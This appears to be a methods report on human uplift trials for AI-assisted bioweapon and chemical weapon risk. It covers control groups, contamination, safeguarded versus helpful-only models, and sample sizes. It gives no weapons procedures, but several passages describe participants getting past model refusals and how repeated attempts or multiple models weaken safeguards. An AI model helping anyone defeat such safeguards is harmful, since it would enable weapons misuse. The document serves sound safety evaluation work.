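Anthropic compared people using Claude Mythos Preview with a web-only group and with people using earlier models. The participants were biologists with PhDs but no background in bioweapons or biodefence. They had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a known virus from synthetic DNA. Graders used a 96-point scale that included 18 possible critical failures, any of which would make the whole procedure fail.

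| Group | Size | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 people | 5.6 |
| With Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| With Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 runs | 4.0 |

Six people used only the web, and the earlier Opus 4.5 trial had a web-only group of 11. Anthropic gives the web-only group's score in a chart but not in the text. It reports that people with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the web-only group, but says only that their protocols were better on average than those written with Opus 4.6. That difference was 2.3 critical failures, between groups of 12 and 10 people.

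No participant wrote a complete protocol. If the researchers had counted only flawless protocols as successes, every group would have scored zero and they would have found no uplift over any control. They could see progress because they counted failures instead. But it is hard to turn this progress into an estimate of risk, because a protocol with two critical failures still fails, as does one with six. Anthropic adds that a large gap would remain between having even a perfect protocol and carrying it out.

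The results for the two older models show why it is risky to borrow a comparison from another trial. People with Opus 4.6 made one more critical failure on average than people with Opus 4.5, although Opus 4.6 is the newer model. The Opus 4.5 groups had four days to use their 16 hours and the later AI groups had three, and Anthropic warns that such differences may have affected the scores. With ten people in each group, the difference may also be due to chance. It is sounder to compare each model with a control group from the same trial, as the Opus 4.5 trial's own control group allows.

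The comparison between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 has weaknesses too. Anthropic doesn't explain how it assigned people to the groups. It describes the tested Mythos Preview as a helpful-only model but doesn't say whether Opus 4.6 was one too. If Opus 4.6 sometimes refused requests, those refusals would account for part of the 2.3-failure gap.

Mythos Preview did about as well alone as with a biologist. The five protocols it wrote alone ranked between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the protocols people wrote with its help. The trial may therefore measure what the model can write more than what people can do with it, though five runs are too few to be sure.

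The company had decided to consider the result notable if people with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 critical failures. This threshold doesn't depend on any control group, so it can't shift as older models improve. The group with Mythos Preview still averaged well above 1.8.

Anthropic has published less about control groups since then. The human trials in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 include a chemistry trial but not the protocol trial. In the chemistry trial, seven chemists with PhDs had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift over the control group but gives no scores. With only three people in the control group, one unusually good or bad chemist could skew the comparison.

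Anthropic lists uplift trials among its methods for Claude Mythos 5.1 but reports no results from a control group. It says it may skip such trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. This is reasonable for choosing safeguards. Anthropic already treats these models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known biological and chemical weapons, and applies matching safeguards, so a more precise estimate might change little. But without control groups on a common task, readers can't tell from these reports how much uplift over the web has grown since Mythos Preview.

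### Access to a human expert

A model would cross Anthropic's more demanding threshold, for novel weapons, if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few world-leading experts. To test for this, a control group with access to a human expert is more suitable than one with only web access. Paskov and colleagues report that some trials give the control group access to an expert, but they don't name the trials.

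This comparison is an exception to the rule about nested arms because it tests whether one kind of help can replace another. Suppose novices who can call on an expert succeed 40% of the time, compared with 20% for those with the new model. The uplift is −20 points, but the model isn't harmless, because few people planning an attack could find an expert willing to help, whereas many could use a model. An expert control is more realistic for a state weapons programme that already employs specialists.

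If the two groups score about the same in a small trial, that doesn't show the model is as good as the expert, because a small trial could easily miss a large gap. Researchers who want to show that a model can replace an expert have to decide beforehand how large a gap they would ignore, then recruit enough people to rule out anything larger.

Anthropic mostly relies on experts' judgement instead of a control group. Its reviewers work with a model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 0 means the model added nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, a 3 means its help was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offered rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The median rating for Mythos Preview was 2. Anthropic reports that two chemistry experts judged Mythos 5.1's help comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, while a third rated it 0. When reviewers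 of the same model disagree this much, their ratings can't replace a measured comparison.

In another exercise, biologists worked with experts in using AI to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three of the six teams testing Mythos 5 included a plant disease specialist, and three had a general microbiologist. Two of the generalist teams outscored all three specialist teams, which Anthropic took to mean that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five teams, the specialist teams scored slightly higher, though Anthropic reports that graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

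Every team had the model, so neither exercise measured uplift. The exercises could show whether specialist knowledge still helps when everyone has AI. To find out whether AI had closed a gap between specialist and general teams, the researchers would also need teams of both kinds without AI, because the two might do equally well without it.

Anthropic filled in the missing comparison with estimates. The Mythos 5 teams had 16 hours, but graders judged that their work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI (72.5 on average). Seven of nine participants in the Mythos 5.1 exercise thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2, quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), reports similar results. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the work without the model, up from 8.4 for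 Opus 5.5.

Estimates of this kind take little effort, but experts can badly misjudge what people would do without AI, as the virologists did when they forecast the Active Site trial. Estimates also depend on the task and on the quality of the work being reproduced, so the drop in the estimate from 72.5 days for Mythos 5 to 15 days for Mythos 5.2 doesn't mean the newer model helps less.

### Fixed and moving comparisons

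Mowshowitz responded to the steady rise in such figures by writing of Mythos 5.2 that "the frog continues to boil". In the story, a frog in slowly heating water doesn't notice the danger until it is too late. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees used the same image for a moving baseline that hides a large total rise behind a series of small ones.

In the example, suppose the developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model that added 10 points to the best existing one. The new model adds only 4, so the developer would not act, even though people now succeed twice as often as they do with the web alone. Small trials make this problem worse, because each one may show no significant difference from the previous model even though the total gain over the web alone would be large enough to detect.

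A developer's own criteria can have the same problem if they compare each model with its predecessors. In a second trial of Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked ten biologists to plan catastrophic scenarios. To count as notable, a plan had to be credible and substantially improved by the model, and the results had to be distinguishable from those of earlier models. Graders found the results consistent with earlier generations. If each new model improved only slightly on the last, graders could keep reaching that verdict for some time.

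A moving comparison is still useful because a developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the release would change. If the new model gave people a 15% chance of success, compared with 10% using the web, withholding it would achieve little while people could download another model that gave them 16%. Almost every capable model from now on would also show uplift over a control without AI, so that control would become less useful for distinguishing one release from another. Paskov and colleagues warn that comparisons with outdated baselines can fail to reflect current, realistic conditions.

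The two sides are mostly answering different questions, and a trial can address both by including both control groups. A developer could then report, for example, that participants using its model scored 10 points higher than those with only the web, and 4 points higher than those with the best open-weight model. The 4-point difference is relevant to whether to withhold this model, and the 10-point difference to how much protection is needed against AI as a whole.

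Adding a third arm leaves fewer people in each, but the same treatment arm can be compared with both control arms. A common rule is to make the treatment arm about 1.4 times as large as each control arm. With 150 people, that means about 62 in the treatment arm and 44 in each control arm. A trial of this size still couldn't reliably detect a 4-point gain, so the developer should report the confidence interval for the difference, not just whether it was significant.

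The fixed comparison takes care to maintain because people grow more familiar with AI even in six months, as an interviewee told Paskov and colleagues. Researchers should therefore recruit a new web-only group for each trial rather than reuse an old group's score. They can also repeat one open-weight model in every trial. Its weights stay the same, so a change in how well people do with it must come from the people, the task or the conditions. A hosted model is less suitable because its developer can update or retire it.

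Later readers can make comparisons that the researchers did not plan only if they have the results and size of every arm, the dates of the trial, and the exact tools and model versions that each group could use. For benchmarks, McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to describe the people who provided the human comparison, how they were recruited and how well they did. They ask developers without a human comparison to explain why and offer another reference point. The same requirements would suit uplift trials, where readers cannot tell from the phrase "significant uplift" alone whether the model added 18 points or 4.

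## Keeping AI out of the control group

An internet-only control is hard to enforce because participants can open a chatbot on their own phones. In a drug trial, by contrast, people in the control group usually have no way to get the drug. For this reason, one of the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected cheating to be a much bigger problem in uplift trials.

### How AI reaches the control group

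Some participants break the rules against using AI. McCaslin and colleagues warn that people may use a chatbot at home after a session and bring what they learned to the next one. A performance bonus can tempt them to do this, but people also break the rules out of carelessness or because nobody explained the rules clearly.

Control participants who follow every rule can still come across AI. Search engines place AI-generated answers above their results, and AI wrote some of the pages in those results. Control participants may also pick up a model's advice from someone in the treatment arm, especially if they know each other or work in the same building. Paskov and colleagues call such indirect exposure "spillover" and use "contamination" only for direct use, but both can raise the control group's success rate.

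When control participants break the rules by using an AI model directly, a few people get a lot of help, and researchers can monitor for this and ask about it. AI content in ordinary web pages helps nearly everyone a little, and participants can't report it if they don't notice it. This exposure is appropriate in some trials. If a trial is meant to measure what a new release adds, the control group should have access to AI answers in search results.

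### How much contamination shrinks the result

Let p be the success rate without AI, q the success rate with it, and c the share of the control arm that secretly gets its full benefit. The control arm's success rate is then a mixture of the two:

**control rate = (1 − c)p + cq**

Subtracting this from the treatment arm's rate, q, gives

**measured difference = (1 − c)(q − p)**

The trial therefore finds only a fraction, 1 − c, of the true difference. In the hypothetical trial, where 10% of people succeed with the web alone and 20% with the new model as well, contamination has these effects:

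| Share of controls with AI's full benefit | Control rate | Difference | Risk ratio | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10 points | 2 | 200 |
| 10% | 11% | 9 points | 1.82 | 250 |
| 20% | 12% | 8 points | 1.67 | 330 |
| 50% | 15% | 5 points | 1.33 | 900 |

The last column gives the approximate number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. When a fifth of the control arm uses AI, the trial needs about 65% more people to detect the same underlying effect.

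Contamination distorts large ratios more than small ones. If 2% of people succeed without AI and 20% succeed with it, the true ratio is 10. If 20% of the control group uses AI, the control success rate rises to 5.6% and the measured ratio falls to about 3.6, while the difference falls only from 18 to 14.4 percentage points.

The same formula covers exposure through ordinary web pages if c is multiplied by the fraction of the model's benefit that people get from them. Suppose everyone in the control arm reads AI answers in search results and gets a quarter of the model's benefit. The control rate rises to 12.5% and the difference falls to 7.5 points, a slightly larger loss than if a fifth of the group had secretly used the model.

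*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment, gives an idea of how common contamination is when participants can leave the task page. In the control group, 31% left it. The researchers found direct evidence of possible AI use for 6% of the group and suspected another 7% because those participants' text had suddenly grown by about as many words as the text of people using the study's AI assistant. The total of 13% could be too low or too high, since the word-count test would miss someone who slowly retyped an answer from a phone but might flag someone who pasted in their own draft.

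Only about 84% of the treatment group used AI, so the groups differed in AI use by about 71 percentage points instead of 100. Researchers can divide the measured difference in results by this gap to estimate the effect of using AI. With the same rates of use, the hypothetical trial would find success rates of 18.4% and 11.3%, a difference of 7.1 points. Dividing 7.1 by 0.71 gives the true effect of 10 points. But the correction's accuracy depends on the estimate of secret use. If 26% of the control group had used AI and the researchers had detected only half of them, the corrected figure would be 8.2 points. The correction also assumes that secret users gain as much as open ones, and that group assignment affects results only by changing whether people use AI.

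The researchers call their uncorrected estimates conservative, because hidden AI use in the control group makes the effect look smaller. That is reassuring in a productivity study, but in a safety test an underestimate is the more dangerous error, because a developer could wrongly conclude that a model provides little uplift.

### How the two novice trials enforced the rule

The Active Site trial relied mainly on technical controls. Hong and colleagues gave participants laptops and phones to use during sessions. Firewalls on the devices and the network blocked every AI tool the researchers knew of, including the AI summaries in search engines, and monitoring software recorded which programs and websites people used. The two arms worked in separate rooms. The researchers also told both arms not to study the subject between sessions, and told the control arm not to use AI for help.

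When participants finished or left the trial, the researchers asked whether they had used an AI tool during it. Of the 76 people in the control arm, 65 said never, two said once, two said occasionally (in no more than a quarter of sessions), and seven gave no answer. Excluding the four who reported using AI did not change any conclusion.

Even a pessimistic reading of this survey changes the results little. If the seven who didn't answer had also used AI, and all 11 had received its full benefit throughout, c would be about 14%, and the true gain in cell culture would be about 16 percentage points instead of the measured 13.6. Some people may have lied, but about 82% of the control arm would need to have had AI's full benefit to make a true doubling of the success rate look like a ratio of 1.1. Contamination can also shrink a difference but not reverse it, so it can't explain why the control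 arm did slightly better on the main outcome.

The Scale AI and SecureBio study depended more on trust. Zhang and colleagues told people in the control condition to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summaries, and gave the benchmarks code names to make cheating harder. Their platform's logs did not record AI use outside the platform, so they relied on hourly pay without bonuses to remove the reason to cheat. That argument applies to most of the ten people who did the written tasks, but not to the 47 who did the longer ones.

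Weaker enforcement is less of a problem for this study because it found a large gain, and contamination would have made the gain look smaller. If a tenth of the control answers had received AI's full benefit, the true risk ratio would be about 4.8 instead of 3.5. The low control scores also limit how much cheating there could have been. Accuracy was about 5% in the control group and a little over 17% with AI, so even if nobody could answer anything unaided, at most about 29% of the control answers could have had AI's full benefit. Looser rules also can't explain why this study found more uplift than the Active Site trial, because they would have reduced the measured uplift.

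### What each measure can detect

| Measure | What it can prevent or reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Study devices with firewalls | Use of known AI tools during sessions | New tools, AI-written pages and personal devices |
| Activity logs on study devices | Visits to AI tools that the firewall didn't block | Anything done on another device |
| Search results without AI summaries | AI answers above the results | AI-written pages, and searches where someone forgets the setting |
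| Logs from the study's own AI platform | Use of that platform by the control arm | Every other chatbot |
| Separate rooms | Shared advice and screens during sessions | Conversations outside sessions |
| Ban on homework | Misunderstandings about what people may do at home | Anyone who ignores the ban |
| Pay without performance bonuses | A financial reason to cheat | Cheating out of curiosity or to save effort |
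| Amnesty survey | Admitted AI use anywhere, including at home | Lies, forgotten use and AI text that people didn't recognise |

Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees recommended an amnesty survey, which lets participants admit after a study that they broke the rules, without penalty. It complements device logs because it can reveal AI use at home, which the logs don't record. People are more likely to be honest if the researchers have already paid them in full. For online studies, where contamination is likely because AI tools are free, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends logging what participants do and checking that the treatment group used AI and the control group did not.

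Paying participants a bonus for success brings their motivation closer to a determined attacker's, but it also gives the control arm a reason to cheat. Without the bonus, both arms may try less hard than the attackers they stand in for. A possible compromise is to offer both arms the same bonus and withhold it from anyone whose logs show a breach, though this deters only cheating that can be detected in the logs.

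Excluding people who broke the rules can make the result less accurate. Suppose that a fifth of the control arm in the hypothetical trial cheats, and that these are the most able people, 30% of whom would have succeeded without AI. Only 5% of the others would succeed, so the true control rate is 10%. Excluding the cheats leaves a control rate of 5%, so the measured uplift is 15 points and the ratio is 4, twice the true ratio. If the cheats were the people who struggled most, excluding them would make the uplift too small. Researchers can't exclude similar people from the treatment arm to compensate, because those people had no need to cheat and so can't be identified. The intention-to-treat result should therefore come first, with the result after exclusions as a check. McCaslin and colleagues also recommend that researchers report their precautions and any notable breaches, so that readers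 can judge how far the result might be off.

### Blocking too much

Strict enforcement can instead overstate uplift if it also blocks help that a real novice could get from other people. Hong and colleagues banned participants from posting, messaging or emailing for advice, to simulate a novice working without outside help, but someone at home with a browser can ask strangers online why their cells keep dying.

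These limits applied to both arms, which reduces the problem but doesn't necessarily remove it. Suppose help from people online would raise the success rate in the hypothetical trial from 10% to 14% for those without AI, but only from 20% to 21% for those with AI, because they can already ask the model most of the same questions. The true uplift would be 7 points, with a ratio of 1.5. A trial that blocked such help in both arms would show an uplift of 10 points and a ratio of 2. If the help added four points to each arm instead, the trial's difference would be correct, but its ratio would still be too high (2 instead of about 1.7).

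In a misuse trial, it is reasonable to put some limits on asking other people for help. A person planning an attack has reasons to avoid discussing it with strangers, and a stranger's reply may come from a chatbot. But many laboratory questions sound harmless, so a complete ban probably leaves control participants somewhat less capable than real novices. Researchers could instead let both arms send questions to human helpers who have agreed not to use AI, and keep a record of the answers. This would be expensive, and the result would depend on how good the helpers were.

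A designer shouldn't assume that over-restriction and contamination cancel out, because nothing makes the two errors equal in size.

### People who won't work without AI

Even a perfectly enforced ban on AI in the control group doesn't help if the people who gain most from AI refuse to take part. METR (2026) ran into this problem when it repeated a trial of experienced open-source programmers. In the original trial, with data from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The second trial began in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first. They listed tasks from their own projects, METR randomly chose whether AI was allowed on each task, and the programmers recorded how long each one took. The data cover more than 800 tasks.

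This time, AI appeared to speed up the work. Returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (from 38% less to 9% more), and new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, and METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. More programmers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. In surveys, 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

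Random assignment can't correct for these choices because people make them beforehand. The comparison is still fair for the tasks they submit, but those tasks are no longer typical. Suppose a programmer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on 60 of them and 50% on the other 40. The average saving is 26%. If the programmer holds back 20 of the 40 tasks that AI helps with most, even a perfectly run trial would measure a saving of only 20%.

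Some programmers were also less likely to finish a task if METR had assigned it to be done without AI, and one finished none of these tasks. Losing tasks this way threatens the comparison more directly because it happens after assignment and mostly in the no-AI condition. If people give up on the longest tasks when they can't use AI, the remaining tasks will make working without AI look faster than it is.

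METR's explanation gives the likely direction of the error but not its size. The refusals seem to involve a minority of programmers and tasks, which limits the bias. Some programmers report very large time savings, but METR's first trial showed that such estimates can be unreliable. Time was also hard to measure for people who worked on something else while an AI agent ran. METR calls its data only very weak evidence of how much the benefit of AI has grown.

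METR is considering several changes. Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, might persuade more people to accept working without AI. Giving everyone a fixed task would stop them from choosing which tasks to submit. Assigning each programmer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would also reduce this selection, but it would have less statistical power and would make programmers who dislike working without AI more likely to refuse to take part. METR also plans to use questionnaires, records of how programmers use AI in their ordinary work, and tests of AI agents working alone. These methods don't require anyone to give up AI, but they lack the protection of random assignment.

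The same kind of selection could affect misuse trials. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone who refused random assignment, so their sample may lack heavy AI users who were unwilling to risk eight weeks without it. If those people are also the best at getting help from a model, the trial would understate what practised users could do. Equal numbers in the two arms attended regularly, so there was no sign of a similar problem after the trial started. Recruiting a typical group may become harder as more people come to depend on AI. Researchers can check for this by asking everyone eligible how often they use AI, then comparing those who join with those who decline.

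## Choosing which version of the model to give the treated group

A developer can run the same model with or without its safeguards, and people may get very different amounts of help from it. Some safeguards are part of the model, because developers train it to refuse certain requests. Others are separate safety classifiers, which block or reroute dangerous requests or answers. If a report gives only the model's name, readers can't tell which safeguards participants faced. Four versions are easy to confuse:

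| Version | Active safeguards | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | None | How much could the model help people if every safeguard failed? |
| Released model with classifiers off | Trained refusals | How much would it help if only the classifiers failed? |
| Released model with everything on | Trained refusals and classifiers | How much does it help people who use it as sold? |
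| Open-weight model that others have retrained | Whatever they chose to keep | How much could it help once outsiders have changed it? |

A model with its classifiers off isn't necessarily helpful-only, because it may still refuse. A helpful-only model also doesn't show the most that an open-weight model could do, because people who have the weights can not only remove the refusals but also train the model on specialised data or connect it to other software. Hong and colleagues give the example of Biomni Lab, a system built for biology that makes significantly fewer errors in analysing genetic sequences, a task the models in their trial did poorly.

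Before releasing a model's weights, a developer should have its own staff retrain the model as a capable outsider might, test that version, and report how much effort went into it.

### How much the safeguards remove

In the hypothetical trial, 10% of people succeed with the web alone and 20% succeed when they also have a helpful-only model. Suppose 13% succeed in another arm, where people have the web and the released model with all its safeguards on.

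| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capability uplift | 20% (helpful-only) − 10% (web) | 10 points |
| Uplift as deployed | 13% (safeguarded) − 10% (web) | 3 points |
| Uplift that the safeguards remove | 20% (helpful-only) − 13% (safeguarded) | 7 points |

Now suppose that after release the safeguards fail for 30% of users, who then get as much help as they would from the helpful-only model. Those users gain 10 points and the other 70% gain 3, so the expected uplift is

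**0.30 × 10 + 0.70 × 3 = 5.1 points**

If the safeguards fail for a share f of users, the expected uplift is 3 + 7f points, which is 3.7 points if they fail for a tenth of users and 6.5 if they fail for half.

Estimating f is the hard part. A developer may know what share of dangerous requests its safeguards block, but f is not simply the share that get through. If the safeguards block 70% of requests and each attempt is independent, someone who tries five times has an 83% chance of getting at least one answer. Someone who needs ten separate answers and tries only once for each would almost never get them all.

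The calculation also assumes that the people who get past the safeguards are typical. If they are unusually good at using what they learn, getting past the safeguards might raise their success rate by 14 points instead of 7, and the expected uplift would be 3 + 0.30 × 14 = 7.2 points. Also, f should count only safeguard failures beyond those in the trial, because the 13% already includes the successes of anyone in the safeguarded arm who got past the refusals.

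Researchers may want to know how much of the 7 points comes from the classifiers and how much from the trained refusals. That can be impossible to settle with one extra arm, because both safeguards may stop the same requests. Suppose the success rates are as follows:

| | Classifiers on | Classifiers off |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses dangerous requests | 13% | 15% |
| Model doesn't refuse | 14% | 20% |

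Turning the classifiers off raises the success rate by 2 points if the model still refuses, but by 6 points if it doesn't. A trial that compared only the two versions that refuse would make the classifiers look almost useless, even though they would provide most of the protection if users got past the refusals.

Trials of safeguarded models also need far more people. In the example, a trial comparing the helpful-only model with the web would need about 200 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. Comparing the helpful-only model with the safeguarded model would take about 440 per arm, and comparing the safeguarded model with the web would take about 1,770. With 75 people in each arm, roughly the size of the Active Site trial, researchers would have about a 9% chance of detecting the safeguarded model's three-point gain over the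 web. A small trial of a safeguarded model will therefore usually find no significant uplift, even if the model provides some.

### Two null results from early 2024

Two of the first uplift studies in biology found no statistically significant effect, but their participants had different versions of the models, so the studies did not test the same question.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports an experiment at RAND, a US research organisation, in which 12 teams of three researchers played malicious groups planning an attack. Three teams were assigned to each of four scenarios. One team had only the web, and the other two each had the web and one of two unnamed models from the summer of 2023. Eight experts scored the biological and operational feasibility of each written plan on a nine-point scale. Plans written with AI were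 not significantly more viable than those written with the web alone. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning such an attack was beyond what the models of the time could help with.

That conclusion is broader than the evidence, because refusals limited what some teams could get from the models. Walsh (2024) reports in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the researchers added a team with long experience of language models partway through the study, after noticing that others were struggling to get past the chatbots' safety features. The new team scored almost twice as high as the corresponding teams. The safeguards may have held the others back, but this was a single team, and its members were also good at interpreting the academic literature on language models. The researchers took its score as a sign that a team's members mattered more than its access to AI. Teams also complained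 of vague and inaccurate answers, which a model without safeguards might have given too.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group had only the web, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a research-only version that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard version. Everyone answered five written questions about stages in creating a biological threat, and graders who didn't know who had used AI scored the answers out of 10.

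| People with AI | Version they used | Measured effect | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's teams | Two models that refused some requests | No significant difference in the viability of plans | Whether models with safeguards helped teams plan an attack |
| OpenAI's experts | GPT-4 without refusals | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10, not significant | Whether GPT-4's underlying abilities helped experts find information |
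| OpenAI's students | Standard GPT-4 | Accuracy up 0.25 points out of 10, not significant | Whether GPT-4 with safeguards helped students find information |

Only OpenAI's result for experts is about capability uplift. RAND's teams might have done better with models that didn't refuse, or vague answers might still have held them back. OpenAI warns that its experts' gain might not appear with the public model. It lists the research-only version as one possible reason its conclusions differed from RAND's, along with its larger sample, different scoring and tasks, shorter sessions, and use of individuals instead of teams.

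The experts' gain was 0.63 points larger than the students', but this difference can't be attributed to the missing safeguards because the groups also differed in other ways. The experts knew more biology and asked more detailed questions. The students were more used to AI, since about half of them used language models every day and very few of the experts did. Random assignment makes the comparison fair within each group but not between them. To separate the effect of expertise from that of the safeguards, OpenAI would have had to give both versions to people in both groups.

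OpenAI's two counts of refusals also differ. An automatic search for typical refusal phrases found refusals in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts' (30 and 3 conversations). GPT-4 flagged 28 responses from the student group and 17 from the expert group as refusals. Both methods also flagged some technical errors. The students clearly had more trouble, but it is unclear how much more.

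Removing refusals can change a model in other ways. In one example, the research-only GPT-4 listed 18 items where the standard version listed 10. It also included more statistics and was more likely to cite web addresses, some of them invented. Some of these changes might raise graders' scores, and others might mislead users. Comparing a helpful-only model with a released one therefore measures all the differences between the two versions, not just the difference in refusals.

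Both studies were too small to rule out a useful amount of help. RAND's main comparison was between four teams with the web alone and eight with AI, and OpenAI had about 25 people in each arm of each group. OpenAI's results were not significant after correcting for the number of tests, but it notes that a single uncorrected test of total accuracy would have given a significant result. It argues that standard statistical methods suit this kind of work badly because they are mainly designed to avoid false alarms, whereas in a safety test, missing a real effect may be far worse.

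### Safeguards in the 2025 novice trials

The safety classifiers were off in the Active Site trial, but Hong and colleagues don't describe the models as helpful-only, so participants may still have encountered refusals that were trained into the models. Any refusals probably had little effect on the results, because the tasks were harmless and looked like ordinary student laboratory work.

Harmless tasks let researchers measure what people can do with a model's help without triggering its safeguards. A trial of the safeguards themselves needs requests of the kind they are meant to stop. A classifier that receives only innocent questions will block almost nothing, and a careless reader might conclude that it doesn't work.

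In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, where the safeguards were on, Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with AI did not indicate that they had difficulty overcoming them. They conclude that current safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use of AI in biology.

That figure is weaker evidence than it appears because it comes from notes participants wrote after each task, not from a survey question about safeguards. Participants responded to prompts such as when the model had been unhelpful or frustrating, and the researchers used software, including language models, to sort the notes by topic. Anyone who met a refusal and didn't mention it would count as having had no difficulty.

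The sorting also seems unreliable. It found refusals by AI models in the notes of 24.7% of participants with AI and 22.1% of those without it, who should have had no model to refuse them. Either the software made many mistakes or some people used AI against the rules. The published percentages also match counts out of 77, although only 57 people took part, so the researchers may have counted some people more than once.

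The scores are better evidence that the safeguards let a lot of help through, since people with AI still got over three times as many answers right as people without it. But many of the questions were about ordinary laboratory technique, which the safeguards may not have been meant to block. On the virology design exercise, two of the four models that the researchers tested on their own refused most or all of the requests. That exercise was also the only benchmark on which AI didn't raise participants' scores, and Zhang and colleagues list refusals among the limitations of that result.

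No participants had a helpful-only model, so the study can't show how much the safeguards reduced uplift. Without the safeguards, novices might have done about as well or much better.

### Which version to test

The main reason to test a helpful-only model is that safeguards can fail after release. Users may find a way past them and share it, or someone may steal the weights. In the example, if the weights leak and everyone planning misuse gets a copy without safeguards, uplift rises from 5.1 to 10 points, and the developer can't reverse the leak. A 5% chance of this raises expected uplift only to about 5.3 points, so a leak may look unimportant on average. A developer needs to know the 10-point figure before deciding how well to protect the weights.

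Helpful-only trials are also possible before any safeguards exist, and because the effect is larger, researchers need fewer people to detect it.

The argument for testing the released version is that most decisions about a product concern what people will get from it. In the example, an estimate based on the helpful-only model would be more than three times the actual uplift for ordinary users. Developers would also get no credit for good safeguards. If two companies' models both have a capability uplift of 10 points, but one company's safeguards cut it to 3 and the other's only to 9, a helpful-only test would give both the same result.

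A test of the released version can also show effects of safeguards that a count of blocked requests would miss. Students in OpenAI's study spent a noticeable amount of time trying to work around GPT-4's safeguards, which left them less time for the task even if they eventually succeeded. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but misleading answers may deter people more than refusals do, because users who are refused know to look elsewhere. Safeguards that gave such answers would produce few refusals to count, so researchers could measure their effect only by checking how well people did on the task.

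On the other hand, volunteers are a poor test of safeguards because they lack an attacker's patience. A student paid by the hour may give up after two refusals. Results also include the effect of any advice participants receive, such as the guidance RAND gave every team on getting past refusals. If researchers forbid participants from trying to get past refusals, they measure what compliant users get, which is of little use in a misuse study. The 13% in the example therefore depends on who the participants are and what the researchers encourage them to try.

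A practical drawback of helpful-only trials is that researchers must give participants a potentially dangerous model. All of OpenAI's participants passed a criminal background check and signed a confidentiality agreement. The experts also worked under supervision at a secure site, where staff took away their phones. Such precautions would be hard to keep up for 150 novices over eight weeks. OpenAI gave the research-only version only to the experts, so its study can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of safeguards. Outside researchers also can't run a helpful-only trial of a company's hosted model unless the company gives them access.

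Running both versions in one trial separates the model's capability uplift from the effect of its safeguards. Researchers randomly assign similar people to the web alone, the web with the safeguarded model, or the web with the helpful-only model, and give everyone the same task and time limit. The difference between the helpful-only and web arms estimates capability uplift, and the difference between the helpful-only and safeguarded arms estimates how much of that uplift the safeguards remove. Both models should have the same tools. In OpenAI's study, neither version of GPT-4 could browse the web. If only the safeguarded model could browse, part of its score would come from browsing, and the safeguards would seem to remove less uplift than they do.

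If a developer can run only one human trial, the helpful-only version is usually the better choice. Specialists can then try to defeat the safeguards separately, which gives a rough estimate of f without hundreds of volunteers. If the confidence interval shows that even the helpful-only model adds very little, a trial of the safeguarded version is probably unnecessary. If it adds a lot, the developer's case for release depends on the safeguards, which should be tested separately by people trying hard to get past them. A claim about how much help ordinary users get still requires a trial of the released version.

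Whichever version researchers choose, they should report which refusals, classifiers and tools were active. Published reports are often less clear. For example, Anthropic's report on its protocol trial doesn't specify which version of Opus 4.6 was used. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues said that it is often very difficult to work out from a developer's model card what an uplift study involved.

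### One model or several

RAND gave each team with AI one of two models, so the effect of each model could be estimated separately. Teams with one model scored slightly below teams with only the web, and teams with the other scored slightly above. Little can be concluded from either difference because only four main teams used each model, but a larger trial of the same design could show which model helps more.

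Participants in both 2025 novice trials could choose among several models. This is closer to how people use AI, since they can compare answers or switch when one model is unhelpful. In the Active Site trial, OpenAI's models produced about 42% of the text by volume, Google's 33% and Anthropic's 26%. However, researchers can't tell how much each model contributed to the results. Comparing participants who preferred different companies' models wouldn't solve this, because they chose the models themselves and the groups may have differed in skill.

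Access to several models also weakens the effect of each one's safeguards. Suppose a participant can use three models and each refuses half of all dangerous requests. If the refusals are independent, all three models refuse one request in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%). If they all refuse the same requests, the rate stays at 50%. The true figure probably lies in between, since developers worry about similar topics but differ on which requests to refuse. A trial with several safeguarded models therefore measures how well their safeguards work as a group, and can't show whether any one developer's safeguards work.

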